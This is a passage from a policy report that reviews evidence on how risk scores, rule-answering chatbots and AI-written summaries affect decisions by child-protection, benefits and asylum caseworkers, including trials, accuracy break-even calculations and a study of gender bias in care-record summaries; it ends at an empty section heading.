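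*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff decisions moved closer to the scores after the county introduced the tool. A technical fault had caused the tool to show some wrong scores, and staff were less likely to follow those. This is encouraging, but staff had just read much of the information behind the score, so a wrong score would often have conflicted with what they had read. An office that introduces a score to save staff from reading the file removes that protection.

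Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared the decisions of Allegheny's staff with those the tool would have produced alone, and concluded that staff reduced racial disparities. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that this comparison is hypothetical, because nobody designed the tool to work without staff. Cheng's comparison measures what staff add to the tool, but measuring the tool's influence on their decisions requires comparing staff who have it with staff who don't.

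Rittenhouse and colleagues did this by comparing referrals from before and after the tool's introduction, from 2010 to 2020. Before the tool, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral involving a Black child than one involving a white child. The tool narrowed that gap by 3.3 points. Among referrals with similar scores, the gap had been 6 points and narrowed by 3.1. The gap in how often the county removed children from home within three months also fell by about 1.7 points, or 48%.

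Most of the change came from referrals with very high scores. For these, the tool makes investigation the default, and a supervisor has to override that default to close the referral. So Allegheny's results mainly measure the effect of a recommendation, and an agency that displays only a score shouldn't expect the same effect.

The study is also limited because it measures how far the treatment of Black and white children converged, not how many decisions changed in total. Rittenhouse and colleagues also report that staff made fewer mistakes for both groups, but their measure of a mistake depends on whether the county later removed the child from home. The same child protection system and the courts make that decision, so it can't independently show who was in danger.

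Their data also cover two versions of the tool. In December 2018, the county replaced the first with one that had a different target outcome, data sources and display, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). The original predicted removals from home and repeat referrals. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the department says it dropped repeat referrals because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. An assessor who reads that "the tool" reduced disparities should check which version the researchers studied and which one the agency now uses.

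### Two randomised trials

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which referrals to investigate. The tool estimated the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years and converted it to a score from 1 to 20. A score of 15 meant a 14% chance and a score of 20 meant 48%. Staff could consult the score for only some families, and they consulted it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

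Grimon and Mills randomised by household and kept each family in its original group if someone reported it again. An earlier trial had randomised by team and day, so a family that was reported again could switch groups. This is a serious problem for trials in child protection, where many referrals concern families that staff already know. Trials in benefit offices have the same problem with people who reapply.

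The researchers linked the 4,681 children in the trial to hospital records, which the agency's decisions affect less directly than foster care figures. Children whose families were in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, about 13 per 100 children compared with about 17 in the other group. If the tool had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff. The group with scores also did better on a combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment, and that result narrowly met the 5% standard. The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance but not the method of combining them, so the index result is promising but needs repeating.

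Grimon and Mills found that, with the tool, staff investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who didn't. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score summed up the family's history, leaving the team more time to discuss the current allegation and recent changes at home. The overall rate of investigation stayed at about 30%, and staff didn't become more likely to investigate children with high scores, so an assessor who relied on agreement rates would have concluded that staff ignored the tool.

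An accidental outage stopped staff from seeing the score when they tried to for 11% of the children in the group with scores. Those children's hospital outcomes resembled the control group's, which fits the idea that seeing the score caused the improvement. But if the trial split the children evenly between the groups, the outage affected only about 250 of them, too few to detect an effect as small as the one in the main trial.

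Alex Albright had found that people can override algorithmic recommendations in ways that reinforce existing biases, so Grimon and Mills also looked at disparities. The gaps in hospital outcomes by race, ethnicity, sex and income were 50% to 80% smaller with the tool, but these reductions could be due to chance. An earlier draft had reported the combined result as highly significant, which the researchers later traced to a software error.

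They also found that, without the tool, staff were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children. With the tool, the rates were similar. The sample contained only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial covering 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors used the scores to decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. Access to the score led to more foster care placements and more services for the children at highest predicted risk, but made little difference to the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

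In Northampton, the tool had its effect on the highest scorers, whereas in Colorado, staff didn't investigate high scorers more often. The fall in later reports is harder to interpret than a fall in injuries, because reports depend partly on who sees the child, and that can change when the child enters foster care.

### An effect that faded

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied another large county in the western United States, which introduced a score in December 2021. Because of a technical limit in the county's case system, teams could see the score in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones, which created a natural experiment. The data covered October 2020 to September 2023 and included about 130,000 observations, each a child named in a referral.

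Teams could close a referral, send it for an informal assessment or open a formal investigation. When they had access to the score, they took up fewer low-risk referrals and sent more of the ones they did take up for informal assessment. The researchers found no such effect for higher-risk referrals. The effects were modest and faded over time, even though teams consulted the tool increasingly often.

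Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that staff may have absorbed the tool's lessons, or learned to disregard it, or that its predictions may have become less accurate. Staff who have absorbed the lessons would also decide better on afternoons without the score, which would shrink the difference between sessions even though the tool was still having an effect. Staff who disregard the score gain nothing from it, but an agency that tracks only how often staff open the tool can't tell whether they have learned from it or are ignoring it.

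The evidence is weaker than 130,000 observations might suggest. The estimates of how the tool changed screening decisions use between 6,845 and 22,804 of them. The paper's methods section describes comparing the gap between mornings and afternoons before and after the tool arrived, but according to the limitations section, unreliable timestamps made this kind of comparison impossible. Without it, the researchers can't rule out that morning teams had always worked differently. After the tool arrived, morning teams took up 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%, and morning sessions received a different mix of reports.

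The paper's results also depend on whether researchers compare cases by access to the tool or by use of it. Teams took up 46% of the referrals for which they used the tool and 39% of those for which they didn't, but this may be because they opened it mainly for worrying cases. With the fullest set of adjustments for the type of case, the supervisor and the date, using the tool reduced the probability of taking up a low-risk referral by about 9 percentage points. Having access to it reduced that probability by about 4 points, which could be due to chance. Access is the better basis for judging the tool's influence because staff don't choose whether they have it.

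Albright has argued that the design of a recommendation can affect decisions independently of the underlying prediction. Haim and Vaithianathan could test this with the cut-off design because their tool also showed a colour from green to red. They compared referrals just above and just below each change of colour. Most changes made no difference, but teams investigated referrals just inside red more often than those just inside orange, even though the families had almost the same estimated risk. An assessor should therefore look at the screen that staff see as well as the accuracy of the model.

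### What staff said about the scores

Eiermann and colleagues transcribed 41 recorded meetings in Douglas County, where chance determined which teams could see a risk score. The meetings covered 207 referrals, and teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each. The county told teams with access to discuss the referral and reach an initial view before they looked at the score.

When the score agreed with the caseworkers' own view, they welcomed it and moved on. They dismissed scores in the middle of the range. One caseworker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." When a score clashed with their view, they usually explained it away, often with good reason. The tool relied on a family's past contact with the agency and did not use the new report, so a child with a fresh injury could score low because the family had no history, and a family could score high because of old problems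 that staff had already investigated.

The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. One referral alleged physical abuse and scored 16, and the other alleged sexual abuse and scored 20. In both, the team had planned to close the referral but decided that someone should look into it.

Two cases out of 207 is under 1%, but only some of the 207 referrals had a visible score, so the rate among those is higher. The transcripts also miss any influence that staff didn't voice. For example, a caseworker who expects a high score may argue for an investigation before anyone looks it up. The teams also knew that researchers were recording them, and the county had only recently introduced the tool. Still, the transcripts show, as decision records can't, that staff questioned the score only when it disagreed with them, so a score that shared their mistake would only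 have made them more confident.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they examined different tools in different working conditions. They are also not entirely independent. Rhema Vaithianathan led the team that developed the Colorado tool used in Grimon and Mills's trial, and she co-wrote both the Allegheny study of racial disparities and the study of morning sessions. The Northampton trial and the Douglas County transcripts come from other researchers.

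Extreme scores influence decisions more than middling ones. In Douglas County, Northampton and Allegheny, decisions changed mainly at the top of the scale, though in Allegheny the default also contributed. In the county with morning scores, most of the change was at the bottom. An average across all cases can hide this. If a recommendation changes 2% of decisions overall but 20% of those for the highest-scoring tenth of applicants, all the changed decisions are in that tenth. An assessor should therefore ask how much decisions change in each band of scores.

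It may also matter when staff see the score. Douglas County's teams reached a view first and then defended it. In Grimon and Mills's trial, teams heard the full allegation, saw the score and then deliberated. Seeing the score before the discussion gives it more chance to help or mislead. This explanation is tentative because no study here compared the two arrangements directly.

Teams made the decisions in both Colorado counties and in the county with morning scores. Grimon and Mills found that the tool reduced disparities more when larger teams used it, and Haim and Vaithianathan consider automation bias less likely when a group discusses every case. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on automation when they had to answer to others for their decisions. A benefits caseworker usually decides alone, so evidence from team meetings may make staff review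 look more reliable than it would be in a benefits office.

The same review found that complex tasks and time pressure can make people rely too heavily on automated advice. Child protection teams had 12 to 15 minutes per referral and still showed little deference to such advice, which suggests that a fixed routine and several colleagues can offset some of the pressure. In the invented office, a caseworker whose daily target rises from five cases to eight has no such routine or team.

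Staff also consider what will happen to them if they are wrong. If a child dies after a caseworker closed a referral with a score of 19, the score will be in the file, and the press and politicians may ask why the agency ignored it. A needless investigation rarely draws that kind of attention. Eiermann and colleagues report that, in a randomised trial in Douglas County, staff who saw scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases and no more likely to close low-risk ones. Fear of missing a child at risk would explain that result, but it doesn't explain the county where scores led teams to take up fewer low-risk referrals. One possible reason is that teams there could also choose an informal assessment, rather than only a formal investigation or no action.

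In a benefits office, managers may question every payment made against a recommendation to refuse, but learn of a wrong refusal only when the applicant appeals. Approving is then riskier for the caseworker than refusing, so the tool will have more influence when it recommends refusal than when it recommends approval. The office can check this by measuring separately how much each kind of recommendation changes decisions, since a single figure would average the two.

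Most of these tools are also simpler than those an office might buy now. The Colorado tools and the one in the morning-session study estimated risk from past records and didn't read the current allegation, which gave staff a sound reason to overrule them. A language model can read the new report, the case notes and the family's history, and give its reasons in fluent prose. Staff would no longer have that reason to overrule it, so it may change their decisions more than the tools in these studies, which had only a modest influence.

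## Tools that answer staff questions about the rules

Unlike a score or recommendation, which concerns one person's case, a question-answering tool explains the rules, and the caseworker applies the explanation to the case. Most of these tools use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software searches a set of approved documents, such as a benefits manual, and a language model writes an answer from the passages found. The answer can be wrong because the search found the wrong passage or an outdated one, because the model misstated the right one, or because the question left out a relevant detail.

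### From a wrong answer to a wrong decision

Suppose the cleaner in the invented food-aid office example takes taxis to her hospital appointments. Her caseworker asks the tool whether a client can deduct the fares but doesn't mention that she is disabled. Because SNAP's medical deduction covers only elderly and disabled people, the tool may answer no, which is correct for most people her age but not for her. Her monthly payment would then be too low.

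Her letter gives the amount, but not the caseworker's question or the tool's answer. She can't tell the tool's mistake from a caseworker's slip of memory, a typing error or a strict rule correctly applied. She would have to know the rule to suspect anything. If she appeals, a second official may restore the deduction without learning that a tool was involved, and the next caseworker who asks the same question may get the same wrong answer. An office can trace the mistake only if it keeps each question and answer with the case.

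Charities also employ caseworkers, who help people apply but don't decide the outcome. If a caseworker wrongly tells the cleaner that she doesn't qualify, she may never apply. She would then have no refusal to appeal, and the agency would have no record of the mistake.

### An experiment with 125 caseworkers

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested how such answers affect the people who read them. They recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits, who had about four years' experience on average and helped clients with many programmes besides SNAP. The researchers wrote questions with GPT-4's help, based on federal records of agencies' mistakes in SNAP cases. Two former SNAP auditors checked each answer.

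Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about clients described to them. Caseworkers were randomly assigned to work alone or to see a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers chose the suggestions in advance, so they could set the share that was correct at one of ten levels, from 53% to 100%.

| Accuracy of suggestions | Number of caseworkers | Average accuracy within the group | Caseworkers' average score |
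|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | – | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 63% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 87% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 98% | 76% |

Even the poor tools helped on average. But between the last two rows, the suggestions improved by 11 points and the caseworkers by only 3. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". Even when every suggestion was correct, caseworkers got 35% of the hard questions wrong.

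Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions. Caseworkers without suggestions answered 75% of these correctly, but those who saw a wrong suggestion answered only 30%. So at least 45 in every 100 caseworkers gave a wrong answer to a question they would have got right alone. On hard questions, caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion answered 13% correctly, which is worse than guessing.

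Caseworkers ignored good suggestions and followed bad ones because they couldn't tell them apart. The correlation between the suggestions' perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, or practically zero. Whether a caseworker followed a suggestion depended mostly on their general tendency to follow suggestions. Telling staff to trust the tool more would therefore lead them to follow more good suggestions but also more bad ones.

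The suggestions saved no time either. The median time per question was 37 seconds with them and 38 without.

### How far the results apply

Several features of the experiment probably made the tool look more helpful than it would be in an office. The researchers asked participants not to use Google or other outside help, although about 63% of them said they used Google at least once a day. In an office, staff can also search the web, check the manual or ask a colleague. The suggestions also appeared automatically, so participants didn't have to think of asking or work out how to phrase a question. Nava, the US company whose chatbot inspired the study, got 85% of the experiment's questions right in multiple-choice form and 76% when its chatbot answered them in free text.

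Other features of the test may have made wrong suggestions more harmful. For each question, the researchers picked the most plausible wrong suggestion they had, and they left out the quotations from policy documents that Nava's chatbot provides, which a caseworker with enough time could check. About 37% of participants failed a demanding attention check in the middle of the test. Their scores didn't differ significantly from the others', and the researchers kept them in because real offices have distracted people too.

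The participants were also helpers, not officials who decide claims. Officials get more training on SNAP and cover fewer programmes, so they would probably score above 49% without help. They could still get questions wrong, since the questions came from mistakes that agencies had made. Officials' unaided decisions are not a high standard either. By a federal measure that includes procedural mistakes, 44% of SNAP denials were incorrect, according to Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*.

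### How accurate a tool has to be

The experiment makes it possible to work out how accurate a tool must be before it does more good than harm. Suppose staff answer a share *u* of questions correctly without the tool. A correct suggestion raises that share by *g* percentage points, and a wrong one lowers it by *l* points. If the tool is right a fraction *a* of the time, the average score with the tool is:

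*u* + *a* × *g* − (1 − *a*) × *l*

The tool helps on average when the gains, *a* × *g*, exceed the losses, (1 − *a*) × *l*. Rearranging gives the break-even accuracy:

*a* > *l* / (*g* + *l*)

The table applies the formula only to the 35 questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion. These questions were harder than the rest, so a comparison with all the questions would count the effect of that difficulty as an effect of the tool.

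| Questions | Correct without a suggestion | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion | Gain *g* | Loss *l* | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 10.4 | 45.3 | 81% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 25.2 | 31.7 | 56% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 45.3 | 9.2 | 17% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 34.9 | 19.5 | 36% |

By this measure, a tool that is wrong more often than it is right could still raise the average score, because caseworkers did so badly alone. The break-even accuracy was higher on the full test, which included more easy questions. A straight line that Gosciak and colleagues fitted to the full-test scores puts it at about 48%, just below the lowest tool accuracy they tested.

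The gap between easy and hard questions is probably somewhat smaller than the table shows. The researchers sorted questions by how well caseworkers without suggestions did on them, and they had only about 16 answers from those caseworkers for each question. Some questions will have counted as easy because a few people happened to get them right. If the true unaided score on easy questions were 70% instead of 75%, the break-even accuracy for those questions would be 72%.

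Experienced officials need a more accurate tool than new helpers do, because people who already know the rules have less to gain from correct suggestions and more to lose from wrong ones. The same chatbot could therefore improve a charity's advice and make an agency's decisions worse. This is an inference, because nobody has run the same experiment on officials.

### Who gets the wrong answers

An average can rise while some clients become worse off. Suppose staff in the invented office ask 600 easy questions and 400 hard ones a month, and the tool answers 75% of each kind correctly.

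| | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 600 easy questions | 450 | 429 |
| 400 hard questions | 90 | 216 |
| All 1,000 | 540 | 645 |

A manager would see accuracy rise from 54% to about 65%. But 21 more clients with easy questions, a group the office used to serve well, would get a wrong answer.

Real tools are probably more accurate on easy questions. If this one answered 90% of them correctly, clients with easy questions would gain on average too. But staff would see a wrong suggestion for 60 of those clients, and about 27 of the 60 would get a wrong answer that they wouldn't have got without the tool. Better answers to other clients' difficult questions wouldn't help those 27 people.

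The errors may also affect some kinds of people more than others. In each test, four questions had answers that depended on the client's circumstances, such as disability or self-employment. Caseworkers without suggestions got 33% of these questions right and 51% of the others. With a wrong suggestion, they got 7% of these right and 20% of the others. Four questions are too few for a firm estimate, but the result fits the cleaner's case, in which an answer that is right for most applicants is wrong for her. The federal records also show that mistakes about medical deductions disproportionately affect disabled people and those over 60.

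The experiment showed no sign of prejudice, since changing a client's age or gender made no significant difference to accuracy when it was irrelevant to the answer. The risk comes from relevant facts that the question or the answer leaves out. It is greater when staff ask about a particular client than when they look up a general rule, a distinction that also matters in EU law.

### Trials in Los Angeles, Colorado and England

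Nava also gave its chatbot to caseworkers for real work. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* (Chen, Esposito and colleagues) describes a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six Los Angeles County organisations. About 65% of those with access used the chatbot, and they sent an average of 14 questions each, or one a week. Use declined over time. The chatbot seemed to make the work less of a strain, but the sample was too small to be sure.

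The experiment showed a suggestion beside every question, whereas caseworkers in the pilot had to decide to ask the chatbot. According to Nava, some forgot the chatbot existed, some preferred official websites or worried about outdated rules, and some felt they already knew the answer. This last group matters most for clients, because caseworkers who are confident in a wrong answer don't ask the chatbot.

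The pilot didn't measure whether clients got better advice. Chen and colleagues estimate that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by 40% on average, but they tested accuracy in a separate 125-person experiment. The 40% also appears to be a relative gain, since accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points from a base of 49%. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, a short summary of the same evaluation, credits the tool with reducing learning costs, a result Chen and colleagues call inconclusive.

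The tool that Magesh and colleagues tested with Colorado's unemployment office helped officials gather facts instead of answering their questions about the rules. When a worker and a former employer gave different accounts of why a job had ended, it suggested topics to follow up and drafted questions for the official to send them. Eight officials worked on 200 old claims, with the tool in some weeks and without it in others, and produced 788 drafts. Six quality reviewers and managers then compared drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

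All eight officials called the tool useful, but it saved an average of only four seconds per claim, which could easily be due to chance, and the reviewers found no overall difference in quality. Officials edited most of the drafts, and the reviewers preferred the edited versions to the tool's own, so staff were paying attention. But they were working without the pressure of a backlog or waiting claimants.

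The trial also shows how a weaker test could have misled the agency. Reviewers preferred the tool's unedited drafts to the questions that officials had originally sent on those claims, by 54% to 31%, which a vendor could have presented as proof of improvement. But reviewers also preferred the questions that officials in the trial wrote without the tool to the original ones, by 56% to 26%. These officials may have been better than average, or have taken more care because researchers were watching. Only the comparison with the same officials working unaided showed that the tool had added little.

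Two officials did seem to benefit from the tool. They said it often helped them find new topics, and reviewers strongly preferred the drafts they wrote with it. Their unaided drafts had been weaker than their colleagues', which fits the idea that tools help less skilled staff more, but a sample of two is very weak evidence.

The British trial tested Caddy, a tool much closer to Nava's. Citizens Advice is a network of charities in England and Wales that gives free advice on benefits, debt and housing. Its branches in Greater Manchester developed Caddy with the UK government's AI unit. An adviser types a question, and Caddy drafts an answer from government and Citizens Advice guidance. In the original design, a supervisor approves, edits or rejects the draft before the adviser uses it with the client.

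The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Caddy* reports a randomised trial in which 80% of the drafts were good enough to pass on unchanged and answers arrived in about four minutes. Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely to report confidence in their advice and 1.5 times as likely to resolve a client's problem. The resolution figure is the most relevant to clients, although it doesn't show whether the advice was correct. Advisers' confidence is a poor guide to that, given how badly the Los Angeles caseworkers judged their suggestions.

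The 80% is the share of answers that supervisors approved, though Stanford Justice Innovation's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* treats it as the share that were correct. A supervisor may approve a plausible mistake or edit a correct answer that is badly worded, so the true accuracy could be higher or lower.

The results also come from a service in which a supervisor checked every answer. SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025) reports that Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice called this check "a crucial safeguard" when an audience member suggested it was unnecessary. But supervisors were a bottleneck, and some advisers wanted to approve answers themselves in low-risk cases. The government's page *Building better frontline services* reports that more than 40 offices now use Caddy and describes it as sending answers "for human checks when needed". If some answers now reach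 advisers unchecked, the trial tested a different service from the one clients receive. Simple questions are the obvious ones to exempt from checks, but wrong suggestions on simple questions did the most harm in Los Angeles.

### Testing staff and tool together

A vendor's accuracy figure describes only the tool, so an assessor also needs to test how accurate staff are when they use it. In Los Angeles, caseworkers given suggestions that were 98% accurate were themselves only 76% accurate. The UK government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* recommends that evaluators consider an experiment before other methods, and a small one is fairly easy to run for this kind of tool.

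The office can take real questions from call notes or the tool's logs and have two experts agree on the answers. Staff then answer a randomly chosen half of the questions with the tool and the other half with whatever they use now, including the manual and web searches. They should type their own questions into the tool, because it can fail when a question is badly worded. The test should also include some clients whose circumstances change the answer.

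If 20 staff answered 40 questions each, there would be 400 answers with the tool and 400 without, enough to measure the overall difference to within about 7 points. If the answers were split into three levels of difficulty, the margin for each level would be about 12 points, and somewhat more if staff tend to make the same mistakes. Detecting smaller effects on easy questions would require more of those questions.

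For each level of difficulty, the assessor should report how often staff were right without the tool, with a correct answer from it, and with a wrong answer from it. Experts or a separate group of staff should set the difficulty levels, to avoid the sorting problem in the Los Angeles data. The office can then calculate a break-even accuracy for each level and compare it with the tool's accuracy on the same questions. If the tool is below break-even on easy questions, the office could limit it to difficult ones, or require staff to open the cited rule before they refuse anyone.

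The test needs repeating when the rules change. A US law passed in 2025 removed SNAP eligibility from many immigrants, including refugees, so an answer that matches an older test's answer key could now be wrong.

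## Summaries, transcripts and drafts that shape the case record

Caseworkers increasingly get the facts of a case from text written by a language model. Models summarize interviews and long files, turn recorded conversations into notes, and draft decisions. Agencies usually call these tools aids, and EU law can exempt some of them because they only prepare material for a decision. But an official who reads a summary instead of the file bases the decision on the model's account of the case.

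### Four ways the text can mislead

Suppose the cleaner mentions in her phone call to the food-aid office that she works irregular hours because of her health. The notes that reach her caseworker could be wrong in several ways.

| Problem | What the caseworker reads | Possible effect | How to discover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | She has a lodger who pays rent | Her income looks too high | Search the transcript for a lodger |
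| Omission | Nothing about her disability | She loses the medical deduction | Read the whole transcript |
| Changed emphasis | She "prefers" irregular hours | The caseworker doubts her need | Compare the notes with her own words |
| Ready-made reason | "The applicant has not shown a stable income" | The caseworker has an argument for refusal before forming a view | Reach a view before reading the draft |

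Omissions are much harder to catch than inventions. The caseworker can check for inventions by searching the transcript for each statement in the notes, but to find omissions she has to read the transcript itself, which the notes were supposed to spare her. Nothing in the notes prompts her to do so, because half a page that leaves out the disability still reads like a complete account.

Johari (2026) similarly notes that the UK's asylum tool rebuilds an applicant's account without marking where the new version departs from the original. Linking each sentence to its source would help catch invented details but not omissions, because a missing fact has no sentence to link. The cleaner would notice the omission at once, but she never sees the notes.

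### The UK's asylum summaries

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two tools the department piloted in 2024 for caseworkers who decide asylum claims. One searches and summarises policy on applicants' home countries, and the other summarises asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. The interview tool went to two decision-making units that happened to be available. In two eight-week phases, 60 and then 45 caseworkers used the summaries, while 15 in each phase worked without them. Caseworkers logged 334 cases with summaries and 95 without.

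Caseworkers took about 49 minutes to review a transcript with a summary and 72 without, a saving of 23 minutes, or 32%. The policy tool saved 37 minutes per case. These figures come from the caseworkers' own logs. Users were fairly positive about the summaries, but only 42% of those surveyed said the summaries contained the right amount of information, and 23% were not fully confident in them. The survey had only 26 usable responses, so that 23% was six people.

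The Home Office examined only a sample of decisions and didn't publish the sample size. A similar share passed the quality check with and without summaries, so the department concluded that the tool had not affected quality, though there are several reasons to doubt that.

Technical specialists read every summary before any caseworker saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore couldn't show what happens when a caseworker receives a faulty summary.

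The review was also too small. Even if reviewers had examined all 429 logged cases, they could have measured the difference in quality only to within about 11 percentage points, and a smaller sample would have been less precise. The Home Office acknowledged that the numbers were too small to test fully whether the effects differed between groups.

The quality check was itself unreliable. *An inspection of asylum casework*, by the independent inspector of borders and immigration (ICIBI), reports that senior caseworkers found only 38% of the specialists' quality assessments of decisions satisfactory in the year to October 2025. The figure had been lower the year before, when the pilots ran. The inspectors calculated that only 54% of decisions met the standard, against a target of 75%. So the tool was added to a process that already produced many poor decisions, and the check could easily miss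 a change in quality in either direction.

All 11 users the Home Office interviewed said the summary had not influenced their decisions. But people are bad at noticing this kind of influence. The Los Angeles caseworkers who used a chatbot's suggestions could barely tell the good ones from the bad.

### What happened after the pilot

All asylum caseworkers have had the policy tool since July 2025, and the summaries came into use on 27 April 2026. The next day, a minister said in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026) that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. But Alsherif and Deen (2026) point out in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that caseworkers don't have to check the summary against its source. A caseworker who reads the summary and then skims the transcript could reasonably claim to have read everything.

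Illingworth argues in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026) that the 23 minutes are time spent reading the transcript, so caseworkers save them only to the extent that they read the summary instead. This is probably too strong. Users told the Home Office that the summary refreshed their memory of a case, and someone who already knows the outline can read the detail faster. The Home Office could settle the question by recording how long caseworkers keep the transcript open and how far they scroll. Caseworkers do face pressure to skim. In the inspectors' 2025 survey, 84% of responding decision-makers believed that senior managers put quantity before quality.

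The Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group, has assembled most of the public information about the tool since the pilot. Specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026 and failed 22% of them, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. They then reviewed 56 summaries a second time and failed 30, or about 15% of the original sample. Both figures are higher than the pilot's 9%, although the specialists may have applied a different standard.

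The campaigners estimate that the Home Office processed about 70,000 cases in that period, which would mean that specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries. Even if there were only a quarter as many summaries, specialists would have checked only about 1%. In the pilot, specialists checked every summary, which kept faulty ones away from caseworkers.

Even the 22% may not include most omissions. According to a Home Office disclosure quoted by Illingworth, a summary fails if specialists judge it unhelpful for understanding the case, or if it scores 2 or below for consistency. The marking form also has a score for relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score can't fail a summary. A specialist might still judge a summary with a large gap unhelpful, but one that reads well and agrees with the transcript could pass even if it omits the applicant's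 account of being tortured.

Applicants can correct the record of their asylum interview, but according to Alsherif and Deen, they can neither see nor correct an AI summary of their case. The Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that the Home Office still doesn't tell applicants when it uses AI to write one.

The promised efficiency is also hard to see in the overall figures. According to the campaigners' analysis, the average monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025. The tool may not have caused the drop, since staffing, policy and the mix of claims also affect the total.

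In October 2026 the inspector was considering whether to investigate the tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The Home Office says that the tools don't make decisions and that it will publish updated evaluations. Until then, outsiders can't get more detail on the pilot evaluation, because the UK's information regulator ruled in June that the Home Office could withhold further information about it, as ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) records.

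### Same facts, different summary

Changes of emphasis are hard to study because nobody can say exactly how much space a summary should give to a person's bad hip. One solution is to change a single irrelevant detail in the record and see whether the summary changes too. Rickman (2025) did this in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* by changing the gender in real descriptions of older people's care needs from a London local authority.

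Rickman used a language model to rewrite each description with the other gender, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and nothing else changed. After removing descriptions in which gender properly mattered, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and pairs whose sentences didn't match in length, Rickman had 617 pairs. Four models then summarised both versions at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. The models were Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024, and BART and T5, which dated from 2019 and served as benchmarks.

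Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences, and BART and T5 showed some. Gemma showed the most.

| Words in Gemma's summaries | Women's versions | Men's versions |
|---|---|---|
| All words about physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| All words about mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Despite" | 753 | 478 |

On average the gap was small, with men's summaries containing about 5% more words about physical health (roughly 4.1 per summary instead of 3.9). In individual cases it could be large. One man's summary described a hospital admission after a fall and treatment for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman's version mentioned only a fall and "subsequent health complications". Another man was described as having "no care package and poor mobility", while the matching woman was described as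 independent "despite her limitations".

Each pair is weak evidence on its own, because Rickman picked these pairs to illustrate the contrast and the models can produce a different summary of the same text each time. The totals are stronger evidence, and a second test on about 400 artificial case notes gave similar results for both Gemma and Llama 3.

Rickman also checked whether the summaries added any of 54 medical terms that weren't in the original descriptions, and found only 18 cases, about one in every 1,600 summaries. Gemma's gender gap thus came mainly from leaving out women's conditions, so an office that checked its summaries only for false statements would have missed nearly all of it. The search covered only medical terms, so it doesn't show how often the models invented other details, such as help from a daughter.

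Rickman measured text, not care decisions, so the size of the effect on care is unknown. A care manager who reads that a woman is independent "despite her limitations" may give her a lower priority, but an assessor who visits her at home may correct that impression. The models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026. Still, two models from the same year behaved differently when given the same records, so an agency has to test the model it uses.

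People also shift emphasis when they summarize. *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, a commentary on Rickman's study, states that Gemma turned facts about women into emotional sensitivity and anxiety. But in Rickman's results, the model that used "emotional" more often for women was BART, which used "anxious" more often for men. The fair comparison for an AI summary is therefore with the notes an office's own staff would write, which will also have gaps and slants.

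### Long cases

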